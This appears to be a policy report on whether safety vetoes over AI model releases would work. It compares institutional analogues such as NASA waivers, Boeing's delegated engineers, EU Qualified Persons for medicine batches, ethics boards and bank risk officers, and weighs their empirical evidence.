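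NASA could also make the change more easily than a company. It answers to no shareholders, and the shuttle had no competitor that would launch first if NASA waited. Boeing was selling the MAX against a rival manufacturer, and an AI developer may expect another company to release a similar model within weeks. A company could set up the same kind of separate office, but the engineers in it would find each refusal harder to defend.

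### Accidents that did not happen

Neither case shows how many accidents these engineers prevented. NASA lost two of its first 113 shuttle flights and none of the remaining 22, but it would have had about a two-in-three chance of completing those 22 safely even if the risk had not changed. After the Columbia accident, NASA also redesigned hardware and began inspecting shuttles in orbit, so even a much longer run of safe flights would not isolate the effect of moving authority over waivers.

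The evidence on Boeing is skewed the other way, because investigators arrived after two crashes and looked for what had gone wrong. If a unit member refused a bad design in 2014 and Boeing quietly fixed it, the case would not have led to a hearing. From 2010 to 2018, American airlines had one passenger death in roughly 90 million flights, many of them on airplanes that manufacturers' employees had helped to certify. The FAA liked to cite this record, which suggests that delegation is compatible with very safe flying. But most of those airplanes were older designs with long service behind them, and the record excludes both MAX crashes, which happened abroad.

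Refusals would be easier to count than avoided accidents. Boeing could record how often unit members withheld approval, what its engineers then changed, how often the FAA reversed a refusal, and what happened to those members' pay over the next two years. When the expert panel asked for figures on whether the reforms to the unit were working, Boeing provided none.

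## Release vetoes written into law for medicines and human research

US and EU law forbid a drug company from selling a batch of tablets until someone inside the company has approved it, so the company cannot abolish this veto by changing its own policy. The people who approve medicines are the company's own staff or contractors and, unlike Boeing's delegated engineers, do not act on a regulator's behalf. US rules on medical research give a similar veto to ethics boards and stop the head of a hospital or university from reversing a board's refusal.

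### The quality unit in an American factory

The US regulation in eCFR's *Responsibilities of quality control unit* (Title 21, section 211.22) requires every drug manufacturer to have a quality control unit with "the responsibility and authority to approve or reject" ingredients, containers, labels, half-finished material and finished drugs. The unit can also approve or reject drugs that another company makes under contract.

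The unit also approves or rejects any procedure or specification that affects a drug's quality, so a production manager cannot get a failing batch through by loosening the standard. The company must give the unit access to adequate laboratories so that it does not have to rely on the production team's results.

The rule is much weaker on appointment and removal, since it sets no qualifications for the head of the unit and does not restrict who can dismiss that person. A chief executive can replace a head of quality for rejecting batches, though the replacement will have the same legal duty. The law also applies to the company directly. A drug made in breach of the manufacturing rules counts as "adulterated" even if the drug itself has no defect, and shipping it is an offense.

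### Europe's Qualified Person

European law gives the veto to an individual. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001) requires a company to have the services of at least one Qualified Person to get a manufacturing license. The Qualified Person must certify that each batch complies with the law and with the medicine's marketing authorization. The authorization is the regulator's permission to sell the medicine, and it sets out how the company must make and test it.

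A Qualified Person normally needs a four-year university education in pharmacy, medicine, chemistry, biology or a related science, and two years' experience testing medicines at a licensed manufacturer. The directive is stricter about competence than about independence. A license holder with the right qualifications may act as the firm's Qualified Person, so the owner of a small firm could be responsible for deciding whether to block its products.

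An employer may dismiss a Qualified Person, but it must tell the regulator immediately if it replaces one unexpectedly. If the replacement happens during an argument over a batch, the regulator has an obvious reason to visit. The duty resembles John Braithwaite's proposal that companies report overrides, although it requires the company to report only the replacement and not the reason for it.

A Qualified Person who certifies a bad batch to please an employer may also lose the right to do the same job anywhere else. Each certification goes into a register that inspectors can examine for at least five years. A member state may suspend a Qualified Person as soon as it opens disciplinary proceedings, and national law determines any further penalty. In Britain, professional bodies wrote a code of conduct for the role, the Royal Society of Biology's *QP Code of Practice* (2015).

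The Qualified Person role looks likely to survive the biggest revision of EU medicines law in two decades. According to Loyens & Loeff's *EU Pharma Package Approved* (2026), Parliament adopted a replacement for the directive on November 25, 2026, and most of the new rules will apply two years after it enters into force. A compromise text that the Council of the European Union circulated in February kept the role and added responsibility for "decentralised" sites, where a company does some of its manufacturing or testing away from its main plant. The company would have to provide resources in proportion to the number of sites and give the Qualified Person access to the sites' electronic systems. Without these terms, one person could be responsible for dozens of sites without having time to visit them.

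### One batch from ingredients to sale

If a European factory makes a batch of paracetamol tablets, some for sale in Europe and some for export to the United States, both European and US rules apply.

1. The ingredients arrive. Laboratory staff confirm that the white powder really is paracetamol and meets its specification, and the quality unit accepts or rejects it.
2. The production team mixes the powder and presses the tablets, following a procedure that the quality unit has approved. The unit can reject the material partway through.
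3. The laboratory tests samples of the finished tablets. The specification might require them to contain between 95 and 105 percent of the stated dose, for example, and to dissolve within a set time.
4. The quality unit reviews every production and control record, including those for packaging and labels, as eCFR's *Production record review* requires. If 200 labels are missing, someone has to find out where they went.
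5. The Qualified Person considers the evidence. The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), part of the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice, lists 21 matters to settle first, including audits of suppliers and any unfinished investigation. The Qualified Person may delegate this work but stays responsible for it.
6. The Qualified Person signs a certificate, which carries his or her name and the date, and enters the certification in the register. Before this point the batch has to stay in quarantine, with labels, locked areas or computer controls to keep it out of stock.
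7. The warehouse moves the tablets into saleable stock. The company may still decide not to sell them.

When a medicine passes through several factories, as many do, the Qualified Person at each European site confirms in writing that the site's part of the work met the rules. The Qualified Person who certifies the finished batch may rely on those statements and on outside auditors, but should have access to the auditors' documents and know the result of any critical audit before signing.

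The Qualified Person has some discretion when production does not go to plan. If a mixer ran for twenty minutes instead of fifteen but the tablets still meet every specification, the European Commission allows the Qualified Person to certify the batch after a thorough investigation, provided that the effect on quality, safety and efficacy is negligible. But the Qualified Person has no discretion if the tablets contain too little paracetamol. According to *The EU Qualified Person*, an online guide to the role, this is true whenever a batch fails a specification in the marketing authorization.

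This makes refusing much easier. A Qualified Person can reject a weak batch on the laboratory result alone, without having to persuade the sales director that patients would suffer or defend a hunch to more senior colleagues. The company can change the limit only by applying to the regulator. Deviations are harder, because a company under pressure to ship can argue that almost anything is "negligible".

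### What inspectors find

Even with this support, quality units are often weak. RAPS's *FDA official details top GMP violations cited in inspection reports* shows that the most frequent citation by US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspectors in the 2024 fiscal year, with 184 instances, was for failing to follow the written procedures that govern the quality unit. Failure to investigate discrepancies came second, with 116.

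The leading citation turned up in between a tenth and a fifth of inspections that year, if inspectors used it no more than once per visit. The lower share is based on the roughly 1,930 drug inspections of all kinds counted in Reed Smith's *FDA inspections in 2025*, and the higher share on the 989 drug quality inspections reported in FDA Law Blog's *Somewhere in Time*. The real share could be higher, because the agency cautions in FDA's *Inspection Observations* that its published counts do not include everything inspectors observe. The same provision was again among the most frequently cited the following year, when there were 2,837 drug citations, according to *FY 2025 FDA Inspection Observations*, a review by the industry blog GMP Insiders.

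Warning letters, which the FDA sends about more serious violations, give more direct evidence about authority. BioProcess Online (2025) analyzed letters that the FDA posted in 2025 and found 54 citations for quality units with inadequate authority or poorly defined responsibilities, 26 for inadequate laboratory testing before release, and 22 for insufficient review of production records. One letter can contain several citations, so fewer than 54 companies may have had a problem with their quality unit's authority. Drug warning letters rose from 167 in fiscal year 2024 to 249 in fiscal year 2025, but Reed Smith attributes most of the increase to a crackdown on misleading advertising, so the increase does not show that quality units got worse.

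None of these figures measures how often managers overruled a rejection. A citation for inadequate authority could mean that a factory shipped tablets its quality unit had rejected, or that the unit never had enough staff to check them. The most common citation is even weaker evidence of an overruled rejection, because a unit can ignore its own paperwork and still reject every bad batch. Inspectors also do not choose factories at random. The figures do show that a legal right to refuse a batch does not by itself ensure that a unit uses that right properly.

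People outside the companies know this much only because of inspections. Simone Pitts, an FDA investigator, told a conference that inspectors would be "camping out" in factories, because staff are on their best behavior at first but then return to their normal routine. Peter Baker, a former FDA investigator who now runs a consulting firm, told RAPS it was time to talk about quality as "a partner in the business instead of a roadblock". He was recommending new FDA guidance, but his remark suggests that some companies still see their quality unit as an obstacle, nearly half a century after the FDA issued these regulations in 1978.

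### Officials who can refuse but not approve

An institutional review board (IRB) holds the veto over research on human beings. This committee examines a study's risks before any participant enrolls, and it can approve the study, refuse it or require changes. Under section 46.112 of Title 45 of the federal regulations, officials of the institution may reject a study that its board has approved but may not approve one the board has not.

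A hospital's president can therefore stop an approved study that seems too dangerous or too expensive, but cannot overrule the board's refusal. If the board refuses a study that would bring in a large grant, the president can ask the researchers to revise it and try again, but cannot let it start. If OpenAI applied the same rule to its Safety Advisory Group, the chief executive could still cancel a launch the group had approved, but could not go ahead with one it had refused.

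These vetoes can block good studies. Two bodies have to agree before a study begins and either can stop it, so an overcautious board may delay a treatment that would have saved lives. The regulations reduce this risk by requiring the board to explain a refusal in writing and let the researcher respond, but they don't let the researcher appeal to someone who wants the study more.

An institution appoints its own board, but the board must have at least five members, including one whose main concerns are not scientific and one with no other connection to the institution. A member with a conflicting interest in a study may not take part in reviewing it, except to provide information. A similar rule at OpenAI could exclude directors of the PBC from the committee's decisions on the PBC's models.

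Ethics boards have no numerical standard like the 95 percent limit for a tablet. Among other things, they must decide whether a study's risks are reasonable relative to its expected benefits, and two conscientious boards can disagree about that. They also do not have to report how often they refuse studies or require changes, so there is no national rate to judge them against. A low refusal rate would be hard to interpret anyway, since researchers who expect a refusal may fix the study before submitting it.

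### A fictitious study

In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, tested whether boards would catch a dangerous proposal. Its investigators invented a medical device company, a researcher with false credentials and a gel that surgeons would pour into a patient's abdomen after an operation. They sent the study to three boards. Two rejected it as too risky, but the third, a commercial board called Coast IRB, approved it.

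Coast's chief executive protested that the GAO had deceived the board with forged documents. The complaint is partly fair, because boards are not set up to investigate fraud and most researchers are who they claim to be. But the other two boards recognized that the proposal was dangerous without discovering the fraud. Coast agreed to stop approving new studies after the FDA intervened, and closed soon afterward.

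The rule that an official cannot overrule a board's refusal did not help here, because the sponsor could choose its board. A company running its own trial may be able to take a refused study to another board, which it pays for the review. The test covered only three boards, too few to show how often this succeeds, but it does show that a legal veto is only as strict as the least careful body that can exercise it. The companies that signed the White House accord can also choose their own auditors, and they should at least have to disclose which others they approached first.

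In a 2023 review, the GAO found that independent boards, most of them commercial, handled 48 percent of reviews of investigational drug research in 2021, up from 25 percent in 2012. These boards can be faster and more specialized than a university's board, and a university has its own financial interest in winning grants. But government inspectors rarely check either kind. The federal office responsible for about 2,300 boards aimed to make only three or four routine inspections a year, and the FDA averaged 133 a year among the roughly 1,100 boards it oversees. After half a century of ethics review, nobody had worked out how to measure whether boards actually protect participants, and the GAO recommended that the government do so.

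### What an AI release lacks

An AI developer could appoint a Qualified Person now, but that person would have very few standards to certify a model against. The other supports for a release veto are also weak or missing.

| | A batch of medicine | An AI model in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a pass | Specifications that a regulator has approved | Thresholds that the developer writes and can change |
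| Inspection | Government inspectors enter the factory and examine its records | No routine inspection under California's SB 53; some developers admit outside assessors by agreement |
| Release without sign-off | Illegal | Legal, unless it breaks a commitment the developer has made |
| Who signs | In the EU, a named person with legally required qualifications | Whoever the developer chooses |

The missing specification is the most serious gap. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a Qualified Person at OpenAI would have had no laboratory result to cite, because the company had no definitive way to measure the ability in question. To refuse the release, he or she would have had to rely on a personal interpretation of an ambiguous framework and disagree with the people who wrote it.

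Better tests would narrow the gap but not close it, because AI models differ from one another more than batches of paracetamol do. Each batch is supposed to be a copy of a medicine that has already been through clinical trials, so a few measurements can establish that it will work like the others. A new model may have abilities that its predecessor lacked, and its users will give it tasks that nobody tested. Releasing it is closer to approving a new drug, which a government agency does after years of evidence, or approving an experiment, which an ethics board does by judgment.

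But some parts of a release do resemble a batch check. A named person could certify that the model going to customers is the one the company tested, that staff completed every required test and investigated the failures, and that the monitoring is switched on. These are questions of fact that an inspector could check later. The same certificate could be a condition for starting a hazardous test. Nobody could honestly have certified the monitoring or the sandboxes when OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations on July 7.

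Such a certificate would not establish that the model is safe enough to release, but executives might be tempted to present it as if it did. The European Commission avoids this confusion by leaving ultimate responsibility for a medicine's safety with the company that holds the marketing authorization, while the Qualified Person is responsible for the batch. An AI developer would similarly need a board or committee that could refuse to release a model even if it had passed every check.

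Lawmakers could make it illegal to release a model without a signature long before anyone agrees on a specification, but they should be careful about making the signer personally liable. A Qualified Person can accept that liability because the standard is known in advance and a properly tested batch of medicine will usually meet it. Someone vouching for an AI model's general safety could be punished for a danger that no available test would have revealed. Cautious candidates would turn the job down or refuse every release, and the company might hire whoever was most willing to sign.

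## Risk officers and independent directors imposed on banks and listed companies

Listed companies and banks are easier to study statistically than Boeing or NASA, because US laws passed in 2002 and 2010 forced many of them to change their boards within a few years, while others already met the new rules. Economists have compared the two groups on measures such as profits, share prices and bad loans. None of these studies measures a veto over a product launch, but they help answer the broader question of whether companies behave differently after an outsider puts new people in charge of oversight.

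### Four rules about boards and risk officers

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, and the stock exchanges added their own rules the next year. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010 in response to the banking crisis of 2007–2008. The table draws on the summaries in an early draft of *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2007) and in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019).

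| Rule | Who has to comply | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, 2002 | Listed companies | An audit committee made up entirely of independent directors, who may not take consulting or advisory fees from the company |
| NYSE and Nasdaq rules, 2003 | Companies listed on those exchanges | A majority of independent directors on the board, and a minimum number on the committees for pay and nominations |
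| Dodd-Frank Act, risk committee | Listed bank holding companies with at least $10 billion in assets, raised to $50 billion in 2018 | A separate board committee with an independent chair and at least one expert in risk management, meeting at least quarterly |
| Dodd-Frank Act, chief risk officer | Listed bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets, as first enacted | An executive with experience in judging the bank's risks, who reports directly to the chief executive and the risk committee |

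An independent majority can outvote the executives on anything that comes before the board, so the exchanges' rule changed who held formal authority. The Dodd-Frank requirements are weaker. The risk committee oversees a bank's risk policies, and none of the requirements in the table lets the chief risk officer forbid a loan or a trade. But the officer reports directly to the committee, so the chief executive is no longer the directors' only source of information about risk.

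Most companies ended up with the boards the rules called for. In the data that Duchin and colleagues used for their draft, about 76 percent of companies had an independent majority in 2000 and 94 percent had one in 2005. Only a fifth of large banks had a board risk committee in 2003, but more than nine-tenths have had one since 2014, according to Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*

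### When outside directors help

Simply comparing companies with many and few outside directors can mislead, because a company in trouble may add outsiders to reassure its shareholders. The outsiders would then seem to have caused the trouble. Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010) tried to avoid this problem by studying companies that had to add outsiders regardless of how well they were doing.

The draft covers 2,897 companies between 1996 and 2005. Thirty-six percent of the companies did not meet the Sarbanes-Oxley standard in 2000. The researchers used this noncompliance to predict how much each board would change, then tested whether the predicted change was associated with better or worse performance.

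They also measured how hard a company was for outsiders to understand, using data on stock analysts, who are outsiders themselves. A company counted as hard to understand if few analysts followed it, if their earnings forecasts were far off, or if they disagreed with one another.

On average, adding outside directors made no difference, but the average combined two opposite results. At companies that were easy to understand, a typical increase in the share of outsiders (one standard deviation) went with a return on assets 1.6 percentage points higher. At companies that were hard to understand, it went with a return 2.2 points lower. A company earning 5 percent on its assets would earn 6.6 percent if it were easy to understand and 2.8 percent if it were hard. These figures are from the draft, but the published article reports the same pattern. The explanation is that outsiders are more willing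 to stand up to a chief executive, which helps if they understand the business and can do harm if they don't.

In *The Trouble with Instruments* (2021), Atanasov and Black reexamined the study and two others like it and found serious problems in all three. The companies that the rules forced to change were not similar enough to the comparison companies. When Atanasov and Black compared only companies that had resembled each other beforehand, the method stopped working, because being out of compliance no longer reliably predicted how a board would change. The two groups had also been following different trends before the rules arrived. Duchin and colleagues had replied to an earlier version of this criticism in 2015.

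The finding is still plausible and fits the theory that led the researchers to look for it, but it is safer to treat it as a good hypothesis than as a measured effect. It also concerns the kind of knowledge used to forecast a company's earnings, and analysts who forecast earnings accurately may know nothing about whether the company's product is dangerous.

Armstrong and colleagues, in *Do Independent Directors Cause Improvements in Firm Transparency?*, concluded that companies can change how much they reveal to suit the needs of a particular board. If so, outside directors who at first know little about a company could become better informed. But the study used the same 2003 rules, and Atanasov and Black say the problems they found extend to other papers that rely on those rules.

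Independent directors may also have less time to question managers than the reformers expected. According to *The changing nature of corporate board activity*, the evidence that the compulsory changes made boards more effective is inconclusive. The paper suggests this may be partly because the rules require certain committees to consist entirely of independent directors, who may then spend more of their time in committee and less with the executives they are supposed to challenge.

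### Worker directors in Germany

A change in German law provides a cleaner test of what happens when the state reserves board seats for people the shareholders did not choose. A German supervisory board appoints and monitors a company's managers, and the law had long reserved a third of its seats for workers' representatives, even in small stock corporations. In August 1994 Germany dropped this requirement for new stock corporations with fewer than 500 employees, while older ones generally had to keep it. In *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining compared companies incorporated before and after the change.

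The study found that companies with worker directors invested more and outsourced less, although many economists would have expected worker directors to push up wages and scare off investment. These companies did not pay noticeably more for the same work, and there was no clear effect on profits. The study suggests that sitting on the same board may have let workers bargain over investment, or made it easier for the two sides to talk and build trust over time.

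This is better evidence of cause and effect than the American studies offer, because the reform came abruptly and a few months' difference in incorporation date should not otherwise matter much. A third of the seats is too few to outvote the shareholders, so this is also evidence that a minority of directors can change what a company does without a veto.

Like worker directors, OpenAI's nonprofit-only directors are in a minority. But worker directors know the company from the inside and represent people whose cooperation the managers need every day. A professor who joins a safety committee has neither advantage unless the company's staff choose to confide in him.

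### A risk officer's standing

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, asked whether banks with powerful risk officers lost less money in the financial crisis. They studied 72 American bank holding companies, which together held 78 percent of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007, and combined six facts about each into an index:

- whether it had a chief risk officer or someone equivalent
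- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether he or she was among the five best-paid executives
- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance
- whether that committee met more often than the average one.

Many banks had a chief risk officer without much standing. Across all years, banks had a chief risk officer in 81 percent of cases, but the officer was an executive in only 40 percent and among the five best paid in 21 percent. In about 69 percent of cases, no independent director on the risk committee had experience in finance.

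Banks that scored higher on the index in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans, higher returns and lower "tail risk" in 2007 and 2008. Tail risk is the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5 percent of trading days, about thirteen days a year. Higher scores also went with lower tail risk between 1995 and 2010, and when the researchers compared each bank with itself in other years. Ellul and Yerramilli cite a similar finding that fewer of a mortgage lender's loans went into default when its risk manager earned a larger share of the top executives' pay.

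But this is a correlation. A cautious bank may avoid dangerous loans and also pay its risk officer well, without the pay causing it to avoid the loans. Ellul and Yerramilli ran further tests and concluded that changes in a bank's appetite for risk could not explain the whole result, but they acknowledged that the two explanations are very difficult to separate.

Another of their findings makes the alternative more plausible. Banks whose shares fell the most during the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management over the following decade, and they did not strengthen it more than other banks did. If the crisis did not make these banks change, their attitude to risk was probably deep-rooted. If an outsider made such a bank hire a respected risk officer, the bank might soon stop respecting the officer.

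### Risk committees by order of Congress

The Dodd-Frank Act made it possible to test this, because it imposed risk committees and risk officers on banks that had chosen to do without them. Balasubramanyan and colleagues (2019) collected data on 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. They first compared how risk changed at the banks that had to comply and at large banks that already had a committee or an officer. They then compared banks just above the $10 billion threshold with smaller banks that still had no committee.

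The researchers found no evidence that the committees reduced risk, and weak evidence that the risk officers increased it. Their later summary, *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023), extends the data to 2018 and reports 120 versions of the test, using five measures of risk. About 100 showed no significant effect, about 4 showed significantly lower risk, and about 17 showed significantly higher risk.

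Seventeen is more than the roughly three significant results that chance alone would produce in each direction if the researchers used the usual 5 percent standard, but the 120 versions reuse the same banks and are not separate experiments. The summary's conclusion that the mandate had no significant effect is the sensible reading, though it doesn't prove that the effect was exactly zero.

The Dodd-Frank Act also introduced stress tests and restrictions on trading, and the first comparison removes their influence only if they affected both groups of banks equally. The 2019 paper found strong evidence that risk fell after the law passed, but the committees and officers don't seem to explain the fall. The second comparison was impossible for risk officers because too few banks were close to the $50 billion threshold.

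More importantly for anyone designing a veto, the researchers could see whether a bank had a risk officer but not whether the officer really reported to the committee, so they largely did not test the direct access that the law was meant to provide. They also could not tell from the directors' published biographies whether all the committee's members understood risk management.

Stulz and colleagues re-examined the same mandate and also found no reduction in risk at the banks it forced to act. At banks that had set up a committee before 2010, share prices fell less on their worst days but were more volatile overall. Where these earlier committees had more members with a background in risk or finance, the banks had fewer bad loans and earned more for the risks they took. These banks, too, had chosen to have committees, so the results may reflect the kind of bank that wants one. Of 61 large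 banks in 2006, the 24 with a risk committee came through the crisis of 2007 and 2008 no better than the rest.

This conflicts with Ellul and Yerramilli less than it seems to. Their index measured pay, rank and expertise, while Congress mainly required banks to create a post and a committee. A law can make a bank hire a risk officer much more easily than it can make traders listen to one. It is also possible that neither matters much, and that banks that are already cautious give their risk officers more power.

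The committees seem to do real work, at least according to their chairs. Stulz and colleagues interviewed the risk committee chairs of 14 banks in 2017. The chairs dealt mainly with the chief risk officer, and none described a chief executive who got in the way. Among chairs whose boards had set up a committee because of the law, none wanted to hand the work back to the audit committee. But the chairs reported spending about half of their meeting time on regulatory matters, such as preparing for inspections, and Stulz and colleagues concluded that these compulsory tasks left less time for monitoring.

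The chairs gave an average of 1.7 when asked how often the committee disagreed with management about risk policy, on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (the maximum). This is as hard to interpret as Zico Kolter's testimony that nobody at OpenAI pushed back against his committee. Disagreement may be rare because the risk officer settles problems before the meeting or because the committee rarely objects. The chairs were also describing their own work, and those who agree to a two-hour interview may be more diligent than most.

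### Why a risk officer might add to the risk

The sociologists Pernell, Jung and Dobbin argued in *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017) that risk officers had made banks less careful. They studied banks' use of derivatives from 1995 to 2010. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a loan or an interest rate. The study covered the 157 largest US banks, according to Ncontracts' *3 Reasons Chief Risk Officers Fail* (2017). Banks that appointed a chief risk officer then made more use of new and untested derivatives, the kind that later did so much damage.

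Pernell and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that many of the officers thought their job was to help the bank earn as much as possible for the risk it took, and they saw a wide safety margin as a waste of shareholders' money. Kim Pernell said in a press release from the American Sociological Association that these officers used derivatives to "bring risk up to the edge of allowable limits". The second is that other managers felt free to worry less about risk once the bank had hired someone to worry about it, an effect psychologists call moral licensing.

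The University of Toronto, where Pernell worked, went further than the study can support when it compared the appointments to making a pyromaniac the fire warden. A bank that plans to trade more derivatives has a good reason to hire a risk officer first, and Ellul and Yerramilli found stronger risk management at banks with larger derivatives businesses. Owning more derivatives also doesn't necessarily mean losing more money, since banks use some of them to protect against losses. The two studies cover nearly the same years, and both could be right if banks with powerful risk officers held more derivatives but managed them better.

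The first explanation is still a useful warning. An outsider who insists on a risk officer should also ask what the company will reward that officer for. If an AI developer judges its head of safety by how smoothly models get through the review, that person may become skilled at bringing each model just inside the threshold. The mission-only rule for OpenAI's directors addresses this problem at board level but does not cover the staff who run the tests.

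### JPMorgan and Silicon Valley Bank

JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion in 2012 on a flawed trading strategy run by its investment office in London. Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012) pointed out that the bank already had both. Judging by this case, Bank Director thought they did not make banks safer. One large loss shows that having both doesn't guarantee safety, but it can't show how many other bad trades they prevented.

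Silicon Valley Bank, by contrast, went without a chief risk officer for much of 2022. It had put billions of dollars of deposits into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. In March 2023 its depositors panicked and the bank collapsed within days. The Federal Reserve, which had supervised the bank, published a critical review the following month.

The vacancy cannot have been the main cause, because the bank bought most of the bonds in 2020 and 2021, when it had a chief risk officer. A replacement in 2022 could have pressed the bank to sell some of them at a loss or to protect itself against further rises in interest rates. Instead the bank removed hedges that would have given it some protection.

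The bank's own risk model showed that rising rates would hurt the bank more than its internal limits allowed. Management changed the model's assumptions about how long depositors would leave their money in the bank, so the model no longer showed a breach even though the risk remained. A strong risk officer might have refused to accept the new assumptions, and in a drug factory the quality unit could have blocked a change like this.

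According to the Federal Reserve's review, the directors did not get adequate information about the bank's risks and did not hold management to account. The review also found that the Federal Reserve's own supervisors had identified many of the problems but did not make the bank fix them quickly enough. The vacancy was one result of the bank's failure to take risk management seriously, and a law requiring it to fill the post sooner would not have corrected that failure.

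### The banks' model at an AI company

Banks commonly organize these roles into "three lines of defense". The business units manage the risks they take, a separate risk and compliance staff advises and challenges them, and internal auditors check the work of both and report to the board. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) proposed that developers such as OpenAI and DeepMind adopt the same arrangement, with a chief risk officer who reports to the chief executive and the board's risk committee.

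The arrangement is popular, especially in finance, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. Its critics say that when responsibility is split across several layers, nobody may take it, and that risk staff who work too closely with the people making money start to think like them. The risk staff may also not realize that they see only what the business units choose to show them. That would be a serious weakness at an AI developer, where the team that trains a model knows far more about it than anyone else in the company.

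He also doubted that AI companies could learn much from evidence on other industries, because they do more research than most firms and their products can cause a wider range of harm. The difference also matters for the bank studies, because a bank's losses show up in its accounts and share price, usually within a few years. An AI company could release dangerous models for a long time without such losses, or even earn more by taking the risk, and a study that measured only profits would count that as good oversight.

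Schuett advised companies to spend less time asking whether the three lines work and more time asking how to make them work, which is reasonable advice for a company that has already decided to adopt them. A legislature that wants to impose a risk officer on a reluctant company still has to ask whether they work, and so far the Dodd-Frank studies give it little reason to expect much from the appointment alone.

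## Why some vetoes change decisions and others do not

Congress required banks to have risk officers, but those officers cannot forbid a loan. A European drug company needs its Qualified Person's signature before it can sell a batch. The table compares these and the other cases by the same five features. Its last column shows whether outsiders know of anything the holder refused or delayed.

| Case and holder | Scope | Override | Appointment and removal | Information | Stop on record |
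|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Safety and Security Committee | Releases, even within the risk thresholds; internal use unclear | None known | Directors of the nonprofit, most of them apparently also on the company's board | Chair sees what the company's directors see; no known staff | Two formal delays; models and dates unknown |
| OpenAI and Microsoft: joint Deployment Safety Board | Deployment above a capability threshold, not training | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None known; one alleged bypass |
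| Anthropic: Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election of some directors, not launches | A large supermajority of stockholders can change the arrangement | Trustees choose their successors | Regular briefings; can request outside reviews | None; it has no power to stop a launch |
| White House accord: a board committee at each company | Safety controls; no express power to stop a release | Not addressed | "Independent", without a definition | Reports from an internal team and an outside evaluator | None known |
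| California's SB 53: whoever the company chooses | Whatever the company's framework describes | The company can rewrite the framework | The company decides | Directors get staff warnings every quarter | None known |
| Facebook: privacy committee and compliance officers | Review of products that use personal data; no express veto | Not needed | Dismissing an officer takes a majority of the committee | Quarterly reports; private meetings with an outside assessor | Unknown; the lists of decisions are not public |
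| Boeing: engineers acting for the FAA | Whether delegated parts of a design meet the rules | FAA managers | Boeing chose and paid them | Close to the design, with limited access to the FAA | No published count |
| NASA: engineering authority, as proposed | Requirements, waivers and launch readiness | Nobody in the shuttle program | Headquarters funds it | Its own hazard analysis | No published count |
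| US drug makers: quality unit | Ingredients, procedures and finished drugs | None lawful | The company, without restriction | Laboratories and all production records | No published count |
| EU drug makers: Qualified Person | Every batch | None lawful | The company, which must report an unexpected replacement | Audits, investigations and test results | No published count |
| Research institutions: ethics board | Studies on people, before they begin | None inside the institution, but a sponsor may try another board | The institution; members with a conflict cannot take part | The researcher's proposal | Two of three boards refused a fictitious study |
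| US banks: risk committee and chief risk officer | Risk policies; no veto over loans | Not needed | The bank, within rules on independence and expertise | The officer reports directly to the committee | None known |

Outsiders know of a refusal or delay in only two of the twelve cases, and the organizations announced neither. Kolter described OpenAI's two delays under oath, and the ethics boards rejected a study that government investigators had invented. Drug makers' quality staff may reject batches every week, but nobody publishes the number. So the last column is a poor guide to which vetoes work. The organizations also differ in too many other ways for twelve cases to isolate the effect of one feature. Economic theory can suggest which features ought to matter.

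### Two approvals instead of one

Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, studied organizations whose members sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. If two members must both approve a project, the organization accepts fewer bad projects but also rejects more good ones. If either member can approve it alone, the organization accepts more of both. Suppose two people each independently approve half of 100 projects. They will accept about 25 if both must approve, and about 75 if one approval is enough.

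Csaszar (2012), in *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance*, ran the first large test of this model, using more than 150,000 stock-buying decisions by 609 mutual funds. Funds that required more of their managers to agree bought fewer stocks. They made fewer bad purchases and missed more good ones, as the model predicts. Funds choose their own decision rules, so some other difference between them could explain part of the result. AI companies would be harder to study because nobody finds out what a blocked model would have done, whereas a rejected stock's later price shows whether the fund was right to reject it.

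Extra reviewers also take time and money. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), Sah and Stiglitz worked out how large a committee should be by weighing both against the value of better decisions.

An invented example shows what a second approval might do at an AI company. The company considers 100 models for release, 10 of which are unsafe. Management approves 95 percent of the safe models and 60 percent of the unsafe ones, so without a second approval the company releases 6 unsafe models and blocks 4.5 safe ones.

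The company then adds an independent committee that must also approve each release. The committee approves 90 percent of safe models and 30 percent of unsafe ones. It therefore approves 1.8 of the 6 unsafe models that management approved, and rejects about 8.6 of the 85.5 safe ones.

But suppose the committee usually has to rely on management's presentation alone, so it repeats management's decision 80 percent of the time and judges for itself the other 20 percent. It would then pass 86 percent of the unsafe models that reach it.

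| Who has to approve | Unsafe models released | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Management alone | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| Management and an independent committee | 1.8 | 13.1 |
| Management and a committee that repeats its view 80 percent of the time | 5.2 | 6.2 |

The calculation assumes that every model is either safe or unsafe, that a blocked model stays blocked, and that management is just as careful when it knows a committee will check its work. It also assumes that, when the committee judges for itself, its mistakes are unrelated to management's. This last assumption is the most doubtful, because the unsafe models that get past management are probably the ones with the least obvious faults. If both bodies rely on the same tests, the committee will pass more than 30 percent of those models.

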